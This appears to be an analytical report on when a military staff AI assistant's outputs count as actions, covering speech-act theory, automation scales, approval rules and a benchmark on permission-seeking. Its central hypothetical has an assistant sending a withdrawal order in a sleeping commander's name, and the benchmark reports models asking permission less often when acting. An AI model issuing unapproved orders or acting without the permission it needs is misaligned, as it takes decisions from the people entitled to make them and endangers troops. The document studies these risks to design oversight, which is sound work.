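The battalion commander may not know whether a person wrote the order on his screen. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens raises the same problem for emailed promises, job offers and orders at work. He describes two responses. The restrictive response is to treat a message as an order only if the reader knows that a human wrote it. This protects the usual theories, but it would leave people much less able to give orders online. The expansive response is to accept that models can perform speech acts, which means giving up the idea that a speaker must intend them.

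Cousens prefers the expansive response and supports it with the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a conversational score. Like a baseball scoreboard, the score records where a conversation stands, including what the participants have promised or accepted. On this view, a message has the force of an order if it adds a new order to the score, whatever its author intended and however the reader took it.

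This view is attractive for a headquarters, where a log of messages already works much like a scoreboard, but it doesn't remove the problem of authority. Harris and McKinney note that philosophers disagree about what the score is. Some think it consists of the participants' shared beliefs, so an order enters the score once everyone takes it for one. Others think conventions and the actual history of the conversation determine the score, even if everyone believes otherwise. An army's conventions require authority for an order, so on this second view an unauthorised order never enters the score.

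Militaries address this with authentication, which lets the recipient confirm where a message came from. Checking only the account isn't enough if an assistant has access to the brigade's official account. The battalion needs evidence that an authorised person released this particular order, such as a code that only the releasing officer holds and that the harness can't supply. If it has that evidence, it doesn't matter whether software wrote the order.

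### An order nobody gave

Suppose that the brigade has no such code, and that the night goes as follows:

1. At 22:00 the assistant writes a withdrawal order, and the harness sends it to a battalion over the official channel with the brigade commander's name at the foot. He is asleep and has approved nothing.
2. At 22:04 the battalion commander reads it and sees no reason to doubt it.
3. At 22:10 he orders his companies to move.
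4. At 22:30 the brigade commander wakes up and learns that the battalion is on the road.

On an authority view, the message was a misfire, like the naming of the liner. An intention view leads to the same conclusion, because the only person with the authority to order a withdrawal didn't intend to give that order.

Other philosophers give more weight to uptake, the audience's recognition of an utterance as an act of a certain kind. In 2014 Quill Kukla described the reverse case. A woman who manages a factory floor has the authority to give orders and uses the right words, but the men who work under her treat what she says as requests. Kukla argued that she therefore ends up making requests. If uptake can turn an order into a request, it might also turn an unauthorised message into an order. The battalion commander's conduct showed that he took the message as an order.

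The inference isn't secure. Cousens points out that theories of this kind usually explain uptake as recognising the speaker's intention. The battalion commander thought he recognised his superior's intention, but his superior had no such intention. We can conclude that an order existed only if we count mistaken recognition as uptake. Anyone with a convincing forgery would then have the power to command troops, which an army could hardly accept.

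| What makes an order | Was the 22:00 message an order? |
|---|---|
| The sender's authority | No |
| The intention of someone with authority | No |
| Uptake, including mistaken uptake | Yes, from 22:04 |
| Uptake as recognition of a real intention | No |
| The score, as shared belief | Perhaps, until the brigade commander wakes up |
| The score, as set by the army's rules | No |

The views differ most over an officer who refuses. If the battalion commander had read the message and stayed where he was, he would have disobeyed an order on the view that accepts mistaken uptake, but nobody on the authority view. An army can't expect officers to guess which view is right, so it may instruct them to follow any genuine-looking message that arrives through the proper channel. He would then have had a duty to move even on the authority view, but it would have come from that standing instruction and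 not from the assistant.

His own order at 22:10 was valid on every view, because he had authority over his companies, meant what he said, and was understood. The soldiers on the road were therefore obeying a real order, although the message that prompted it may not have been one. If the brigade commander decides at 22:30 that the withdrawal is a good idea, he can order it to continue. From then on, the battalion actually has the authority to withdraw that it only seemed to have before.

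Sending the message was still an action, even if the message was not a valid order, just as forging a cheque is an action even though it pays no one. The assistant used the commander's name without permission, and a battalion left its position as a result. Describing this as impersonation doesn't require an intent to deceive, though the word may suggest one. The assistant might have wrongly concluded from its instructions that the commander had approved the order. An investigator can still establish from the log and the commander's testimony that the message used his name without his approval.

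If an order requires authority, the order criterion counts a message that a commander approved as an action, but not one that nobody approved. It would therefore miss the most dangerous message of the night, which was unauthorised. The sensible fix is to count any message presented as an order to people who would have to obey it if it were genuine. This version is also easier to apply, because the harness can check the recipient, the channel and the name at the foot of the message, but not whether the commander has the authority or meant to use it.

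### What the criterion adds and what it leaves out

An order creates a duty as soon as it arrives. In the recall window example, the troops set off 10 minutes after the order reached them, and the reversibility criterion counted nothing as an action until then. But the battalion commander had to abandon his plans for the night and wake his drivers as soon as the order arrived. The independent-check criterion also misses this duty. Under that criterion, sending an order doesn't count as an action if an officer has reviewed it carefully, even though it binds the battalion as firmly as one nobody reviewed.

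A sent order counts as an action under the boundary and third-party criteria, but these criteria do not distinguish it from an ordinary message. "The second battalion will leave at two" and "Second battalion, leave at two" may change the same server and give the same people the same information, but only the latter is an order to leave.

An assistant's output can be an order even when none of the other criteria would class it as an action. Suppose a commander has told the night staff to follow the assistant's advice, and the assistant writes on the duty officer's screen that she should close the southern road. She then has to close it, even though the assistant has made no tool call and changed nothing outside its own interface. She is the user, so no third party is involved yet, and there is nothing to undo yet. If she also checks the facts carefully, the output counts as advice under the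 independent-check criterion.

The criterion's weakness is that an order is always "an order to someone", as Fuiorea puts it. When the assistant asks the control software to turn the camera, the wording may resemble a command, but software has no duties and can't obey as a soldier does. If a corporal operated the camera, the same words, backed by the commander's authority, would be an order. If software replaced him, the output would no longer meet the criterion, even though the camera would still turn and nobody would be left who could object.

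The criterion also misses the relabelled contact. "Hostile" has the form of a report about a vehicle, and the assistant needn't address it to anyone in particular. The label differs from the map marks that Salt treats as standing orders, such as a boundary line that units must not cross or a free-fire zone where they must shoot at anything without challenge. If an assistant drew a free-fire zone around the northern bridge, the repaired criterion would rightly count that as an action. But the label only describes the vehicle and leaves the instruction to the rules for opening fire. If those rules oblige units to engage every hostile contact, changing the label imposes a duty to shoot and could be called an order in effect. If they only permit units to fire, the change imposes no duty on anyone, but a gunner may still kill the people in the vehicle because of it.

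## The criteria compared on the same eight outputs

The relabelled contact is an action by some criteria but not others, and the same is true of the other seven outputs. The table below uses the version of each criterion that has held up best so far. In these versions, the boundary encloses the model and its harness. An effect on a third party counts only if nobody has to make a further choice before it happens. Orders include any message presented as an order to people who would have to obey a genuine one. "Yes" means the output is an action by that criterion.

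| Output | Takes effect outside | Affects third parties | Irreversible | Unchecked | An order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommendation | No | No | Depends on whether reading it counts as an effect | Depends on whether the officer tests it | Depends on whether the commander has told staff to follow it |
| 2. Draft, private folder | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Draft, shared folder | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether a battalion has opened it | Yes | No |
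| 4. Bridge query | No | Depends on whether agency staff can read it | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Message to neighbours | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether anyone has read it | Yes | No |
| 6. Camera turned | Yes | Depends on who else relies on the camera | Depends on what it missed | Yes | No |
| 7. Contact marked "hostile" | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether anyone acts before a correction | Yes | Depends on whether the rules oblige units to fire |
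| 8. Order in commander's name | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the troops have moved | Yes | Yes |

No row has the same answer all the way across. The sent order comes closest, since only its reversibility is in doubt.

The "unchecked" column reflects how the headquarters works more than the outputs themselves. It is nearly uniform because the harness in these examples runs tool calls without waiting for anyone to review them. If a competent officer reviewed all seven tool calls before they ran, every "yes" in the column would become "no", but the camera would still turn and the order would still bind the battalions.

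### Where the answers differ

Whether the criteria count the recommendation as an action depends on the people who receive it. Sharma and colleagues included a strict rule in the instructions for their automated analysis of conversations. A user keeps full agency only by "actively making decisions, not just theoretically able to reject advice", and someone who keeps asking what to do has delegated the choice, even if the assistant hedges. By that rule, an officer who asks for a route every night and always takes it has handed over the decision. But the rule applies to a pattern over many exchanges, so a headquarters could cite it as a reason to review how she works, though not as a reason to reclassify Tuesday's recommendation.

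The two drafts have the same text and marking, so a test based only on wording would give them the same result. The boundary criterion also gives them the same result, because saving either draft changes a folder. The drafts differ only in the third-party and reversibility columns, because both of those criteria depend on who can open the file.

Under the third-party and reversibility criteria, the bridge query can count as an action, but so can a harmless request for the weather forecast. Under the boundary criterion, the bridge query does not count as an action. The query matters because of what a reader could infer from it, and none of the five criteria covers that.

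Turning the camera and relabelling the contact are both actions by the boundary criterion, whatever happens next. Applying the third-party or reversibility criterion to either one requires facts that the tool call doesn't contain, such as whether a patrol will cross the southern bridge in the next ten minutes.

The criteria disagree about the message to the neighbours in a simpler way. The message isn't an order, so the order criterion classifies it correctly on that point. But if only orders counted as actions, the assistant could send anyone any other message without it counting as an action.

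We can judge which of these answers are mistakes by whether somebody lost a decision that was theirs to make. This standard comes from the discussion of advice, and the next table uses it.

| Criterion | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out | Can software apply it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect outside | A save to the officer's own folder | The bridge query | Yes, from the tool and destination |
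| Affects third parties | A routine request that someone else's server logs | The unrequested deletion of the officer's only plan | Sometimes, from a list of recipients |
| Irreversible | A "received, thank you" message | A camera turned away and then back | Only with facts about timing and recipients |
| Unchecked | The time of day, if an officer takes it on trust | A carefully reviewed order, which still binds | For a workflow, but not for one output |
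| An order | Little | The camera, the query and the message | Mostly, from the channel, recipient and name |

The order criterion includes almost nothing by mistake, but it covers only a small part of what a staff assistant does. The boundary criterion's mistakes are less serious than those of the other criteria. A needless log entry for a private draft takes up some storage, and a headquarters can write a separate rule for queries.

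### Rashid's four criteria

Since each criterion fails in some cases, one option is to combine them. *From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026, *Minds and Machines*) combines four criteria: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. Rashid uses them to determine when the output of systems that look up documents before they answer, and can now also call tools, stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world.

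The article's abstract calls this a "threshold account" but doesn't specify how the criteria combine. In *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a post about the article, Rashid turns them into four questions:

- Can the system change something outside itself?
- Does it decide how to do the task, or only carry out exact instructions?
- Would people struggle to reverse the results?
- Is anything important at stake, such as a person, a right, an institution, resources or trust?

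Rashid writes that if "the answer to these questions is yes", the system is no longer a simple assistant and has "delegated executable authority". This most naturally means that an output must meet all four criteria, though he doesn't say explicitly that a single "no" is enough to avoid that classification.

Causal efficacy is close to the boundary criterion. Moral salience includes harm to the user as well as effects on third parties, so it would cover the officer's deleted plan. Rashid has no counterpart to the order criterion, although an order would normally count as morally salient.

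The autonomy criterion concerns how much the assistant had to decide before writing its output, whereas the independent-check criterion concerns what happens afterward. If the officer types "point camera 3 at the northern bridge", she has chosen the means, so on the strict reading the assistant hasn't acted when the camera turns. That seems reasonable for assigning blame, but it is a poor rule for keeping records, because an investigator still needs to know when the camera moved and on whose instruction.

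The strict reading works less well for an order that is easy to recall. Suppose a battalion is due to leave tomorrow afternoon. This evening the assistant, unprompted, chooses the northern bridge and sends a withdrawal order in the commander's name. It has changed something outside itself, chosen the means and affected several hundred people. But the staff have most of a day to notice and cancel the order, so its main consequences aren't hard to undo, and the strict reading doesn't count it as an action. It would count the same message as an action if the battalion were about to leave. So if nobody notices the mistake, this evening's message becomes an action some time tomorrow, although the assistant has done nothing more.

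Rashid could reply that some consequences are already permanent, such as the sleep that the battalion commander and his drivers have lost. The order would then count as an action, but almost everything an assistant executes uses a little of someone's time, so the irreversibility criterion would exclude very little.

He could also reply that he wants to identify outputs that need governing, and that an order with a long recall window needs less governing. This is a better defence, but it fits poorly with his remedies. He proposes that designers make actions traceable, limit what a system may do, and preserve opportunities to interrupt or correct it, which he calls operational reversibility. If an output must be irreversible to count as an action, then relabelling a contact on the shared map would stop being an action once the map had a good undo function, and his account would no longer pick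 it out for governing.

### All, any or one after another

If an output had to meet all five criteria in the first table to count as an action, at most two of the eight would qualify. The relabelled contact would qualify only if the rules oblige units to fire and someone acts before a correction. The sent order would qualify only if the troops have already moved. A headquarters would therefore learn that an output was an action too late to use the information.

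This kind of rule can be hard to recognise in practice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent, has one at the middle of its five levels. At that level, an agent's action must have human approval, be reversible to a previous step, or come with some means of limiting the damage. The rule stops only actions that lack all three safeguards, so the easily recalled order would go out without approval.

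Counting an output as an action when it meets any one of the five criteria has the opposite result. All seven tool calls become actions, and so does the recommendation if the officer is careless. Anyone who required approval for every action would then again have to confirm each private draft.

A narrower version works better. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes "escalation triggers", which let an agent run by itself until a specific warning sign appears. Its examples are sensitive data, an irreversible operation and confidence below a set level. An assistant could save private drafts all night without setting off any of these triggers, while the bridge query would set off the sensitive-data trigger if somebody had listed the bridge's name as sensitive. Low confidence is a weaker trigger for a staff, because an assistant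 may misread a 40-tonne limit as 70 with high confidence.

Counting the definite "yes" answers, and treating three as enough to make an output an action, would not be a good compromise between the criteria, because the count doesn't reflect how serious the consequences could be. The camera gets two, the same as a draft in a private folder. The relabelled contact and a draft in a shared folder both get three, although only the relabelling could lead to a farmer being shot.

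All these methods combine the criteria to decide a single label. They can instead be used to answer separate questions, each with its own practical consequence. The following sequence is original to this report and has not been tested.

1. Did software execute anything? If so, log the tool call, the account and the earlier state.
2. Will a person or another program act on the output before an independent check? If so, put a check in front of it or withhold the assistant's permission.
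3. Does it claim authority over the people who receive it? If so, an authorised person has to release it.
4. How reversible is the effect? The less time there is to undo it, the stronger the case for approval before execution instead of a review afterwards.
5. Whom does it affect? The answer determines who is entitled to approve it.

If the first three answers are all "no", the output is advice and the last two questions don't apply. A single "no" doesn't end the sequence. For example, if the commander has told the night staff to follow the assistant's advice, its recommendation binds them even without a tool call, so the answer to the third question is "yes".

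### The shared draft, step by step

Suppose the assistant saves its draft order in the shared folder at 21:00, and the draft gives the northern bridge's limit as 70 tonnes when the real limit is 40.

The harness executed a save, so the first answer is "yes". The log should include the folder name, because nothing else in the call distinguishes this save from a private one.

The second answer depends on what the battalions do with drafts. If their staffs only sketch timetables and wait for the released order, nobody has relied on the wrong limit yet. But if a battalion's supply officer opens the file at 21:20 and sends six tank transporters to wait by the northern bridge, he has acted on an unchecked figure, and the answer is "yes". The brigade can find out how battalions usually behave by asking what they did after the last few drafts. Until it knows, it should assume that someone will act.

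The third answer is "no" as long as readers can see the word "draft". That could change even if the assistant stays the same. A battalion might use software that copies the text of new files into the battalion's planning system without the "draft" marking, or the commander might have told battalions to prepare based on any draft in the folder.

Reversibility changes at 21:20. Until then the officer can delete the file before anyone outside her section sees it. Afterwards she has to find out who opened it, send them a correction and get the transporters back. A short delay before files become visible would help only if someone used it to check the limit.

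The draft affects the battalions' staffs and their soldiers, so the brigade commander can approve it or let the operations officer do so. If the neighbouring brigade could also open the folder, the commander's approval wouldn't be enough.

The assistant may write the draft by itself, but an officer should check its facts against the original sources before it goes into the shared folder. The private draft needs only the log entry, because nobody acts on it, it claims no authority, the officer can delete it, and it affects no one else.

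The sequence handles the bridge query better than the boundary criterion because it starts with execution rather than a change of state. Software executed the query, the agency's server acted on it before anyone reviewed it, and the brigade can't take it back. A weather request gets the same answers to the first four questions. The answers to the fifth differ because the bridge query may expose the battalions, while the weather request exposes nobody.

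Nobody could answer five questions for every call an assistant makes in a night. Administrators would have to answer them once for each tool and destination, then review the answers when something changes. The second answer is the most likely to go out of date because it depends on other people's habits.

### Scales instead of a line

Many engineers would consider the search for a dividing line misguided. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. The levels in between cover most of the arrangements a headquarters might use. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option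 before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. An assistant that sends an order unless the officer objects within thirty seconds is at level 6.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension, the stage of the task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have a different level of automation. A designer would set these levels mainly by their effects on human performance, such as workload and complacency, and then by the machine's reliability and how serious errors would be.

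On this view, turning the camera is a highly automated way of acquiring information, and a headquarters should ask whether that much automation is wise. Nobody needs to settle whether turning the camera is an action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a recent version of the idea, in which autonomy is "multidimensional and continuous" and depends partly on where people use the system.

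The scales describe some things better than the label "action" or "advice" can. For example, they distinguish an officer who has to approve an order from one who has thirty seconds to stop it. Stages are less helpful for judging danger. Relabelling a contact counts as analysis, but it can lead to more deaths than many things that belong to the last stage.

Some human-factors researchers also doubt the evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a colleague, Kaber, that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which surely include a brigade headquarters on the night of a withdrawal.

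Some newer scales for AI agents rank the agent's performance, some its role and some its user's role, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The same level number can therefore mean different things. At level 2 in *Separating Capability from Permission*, an agent may only make suggestions, and people do all the execution. At level 2 in the scale that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses, the user and the agent plan and execute together. A brigade buying a "level 2" assistant couldn't tell from the label whether it can move cameras.

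The main objection to the scales is practical. Autonomy may be continuous, but an approval rule has to settle whether the harness executes or holds each call the model writes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which set out the scale that the TrustX framework uses, has this problem at its fourth level, where the user approves only "consequential actions". It lists as an open question how to detect such actions when the user hasn't specified them. Even if an assistant is rated level 4, somebody still has to decide whether saving to the shared folder is consequential.

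*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a privacy experiment in which a working agent wrote messages for participants at one of three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, participants approved or edited each message. At the highest, the agent sent every message itself. At the middle level, it sent messages automatically but withheld any in which it detected potentially sensitive information, so this level was again a yes-or-no test applied to each message.

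Rules impose cut-offs even on time, which is continuous. ARI, a US policy group, proposes that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack. It regards human judgment below that limit as presumptively unreliable in many situations, though it accepts that training, experience and screen design also matter. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a target is obviously wrong, but not to find out what a vehicle near a bridge is carrying. Such a rule therefore sets a minimum time but doesn't establish that a check took place.

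Defenders of the scales can argue that no single line will serve every purpose, and they seem to be right. The sequence above draws separate lines for logging, checking and release. But a headquarters still has to decide where each line falls.

### Who applies the test

The simplest arrangement would be to let the assistant decide when to ask. The benchmark *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tests how well models do this when the action is harmless and the only doubt is whether the user has permitted it.

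The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can go ahead, check whether the user permits the action, request a missing fact, or refuse. To see what changes a model's decision, Pochampally arranged 96 of the scenarios in 48 pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times.

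Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks and gave the models 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. The models could ask the user a question in every task. All ten asked less often when they had to do the tasks themselves than when they were shown a proposed action.

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
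| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (incomplete runs) | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (incomplete runs) | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The drop ranges from 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 43.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The drop in simple requests for permission may be larger than these figures. The eight models with complete runs asked 227 questions while acting, and only 120 were simple requests for permission. The others offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information.

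Pochampally doesn't settle on a cause, because the two settings differ in several ways, any of which could explain the gap. When acting, the model has to construct its own action instead of being shown a proposed one, answers in a different format and gets no mention of permission. The result shows that a model's judgments don't carry over reliably to its behaviour, and Pochampally recommends varying the differences separately to find out why.

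The scenarios are also short and synthetic, and the reference answers came from three computer-science students, who split two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios with a majority answer. Since three careful readers with the same facts often disagreed about when an agent should ask, a headquarters can't expect its officers to agree without a written rule.

When Pochampally changed whether other people would see the result, the models' readiness to act changed little, ranging from a 16.7-point drop to a 1.7-point rise. Making the result permanent had a larger effect, lowering readiness by 16.7 to 63.3 points. The visibility pairs came from only three families of scenarios, so the visibility result may not hold elsewhere. Still, an assistant that decides for itself when to ask could easily treat the draft in the shared folder like the one in the private folder.

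A good score on such a test can also mislead. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. A brigade that chose an assistant by how often it agreed with officers might get one that reacts to alarming words and overlooks what has changed.

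The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them cases in which a written policy determined the answer, and their accuracy, averaged over cases for acting and cases for asking, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent. One of the three was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the largest drop in the main comparison. In all six errors, the model asked a question when it should have acted. The models made no mistakes on 17 decisions from simulated retail work, in which they could use tools. These cases were easy and supplied the relevant facts, so the results don't show that an assistant could work out for itself which battalions read a folder.

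This favours having people write the test in advance and having the harness apply it. The officer at the keyboard shouldn't decide whether her own review counts as an independent check. Administrators can be responsible for the tools and folders, and the commander or his deputy can decide who may release an order. The model can still draft the call and point out doubts. Wu adds that the system should refuse a request it doesn't support instead of improvising a similar action. For instance, if the shared folder is unavailable, the harness shouldn't let the assistant email the draft to the battalions.

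The harness also has to present its questions in a form that an officer can answer. In *DelegationBench*, the model acted on a plain "yes" after 97.5 per cent of simple permission questions, but after only a third of questions about timing. An officer can't answer "Should I send this now or wait until the commander wakes?" by pressing an approve button.
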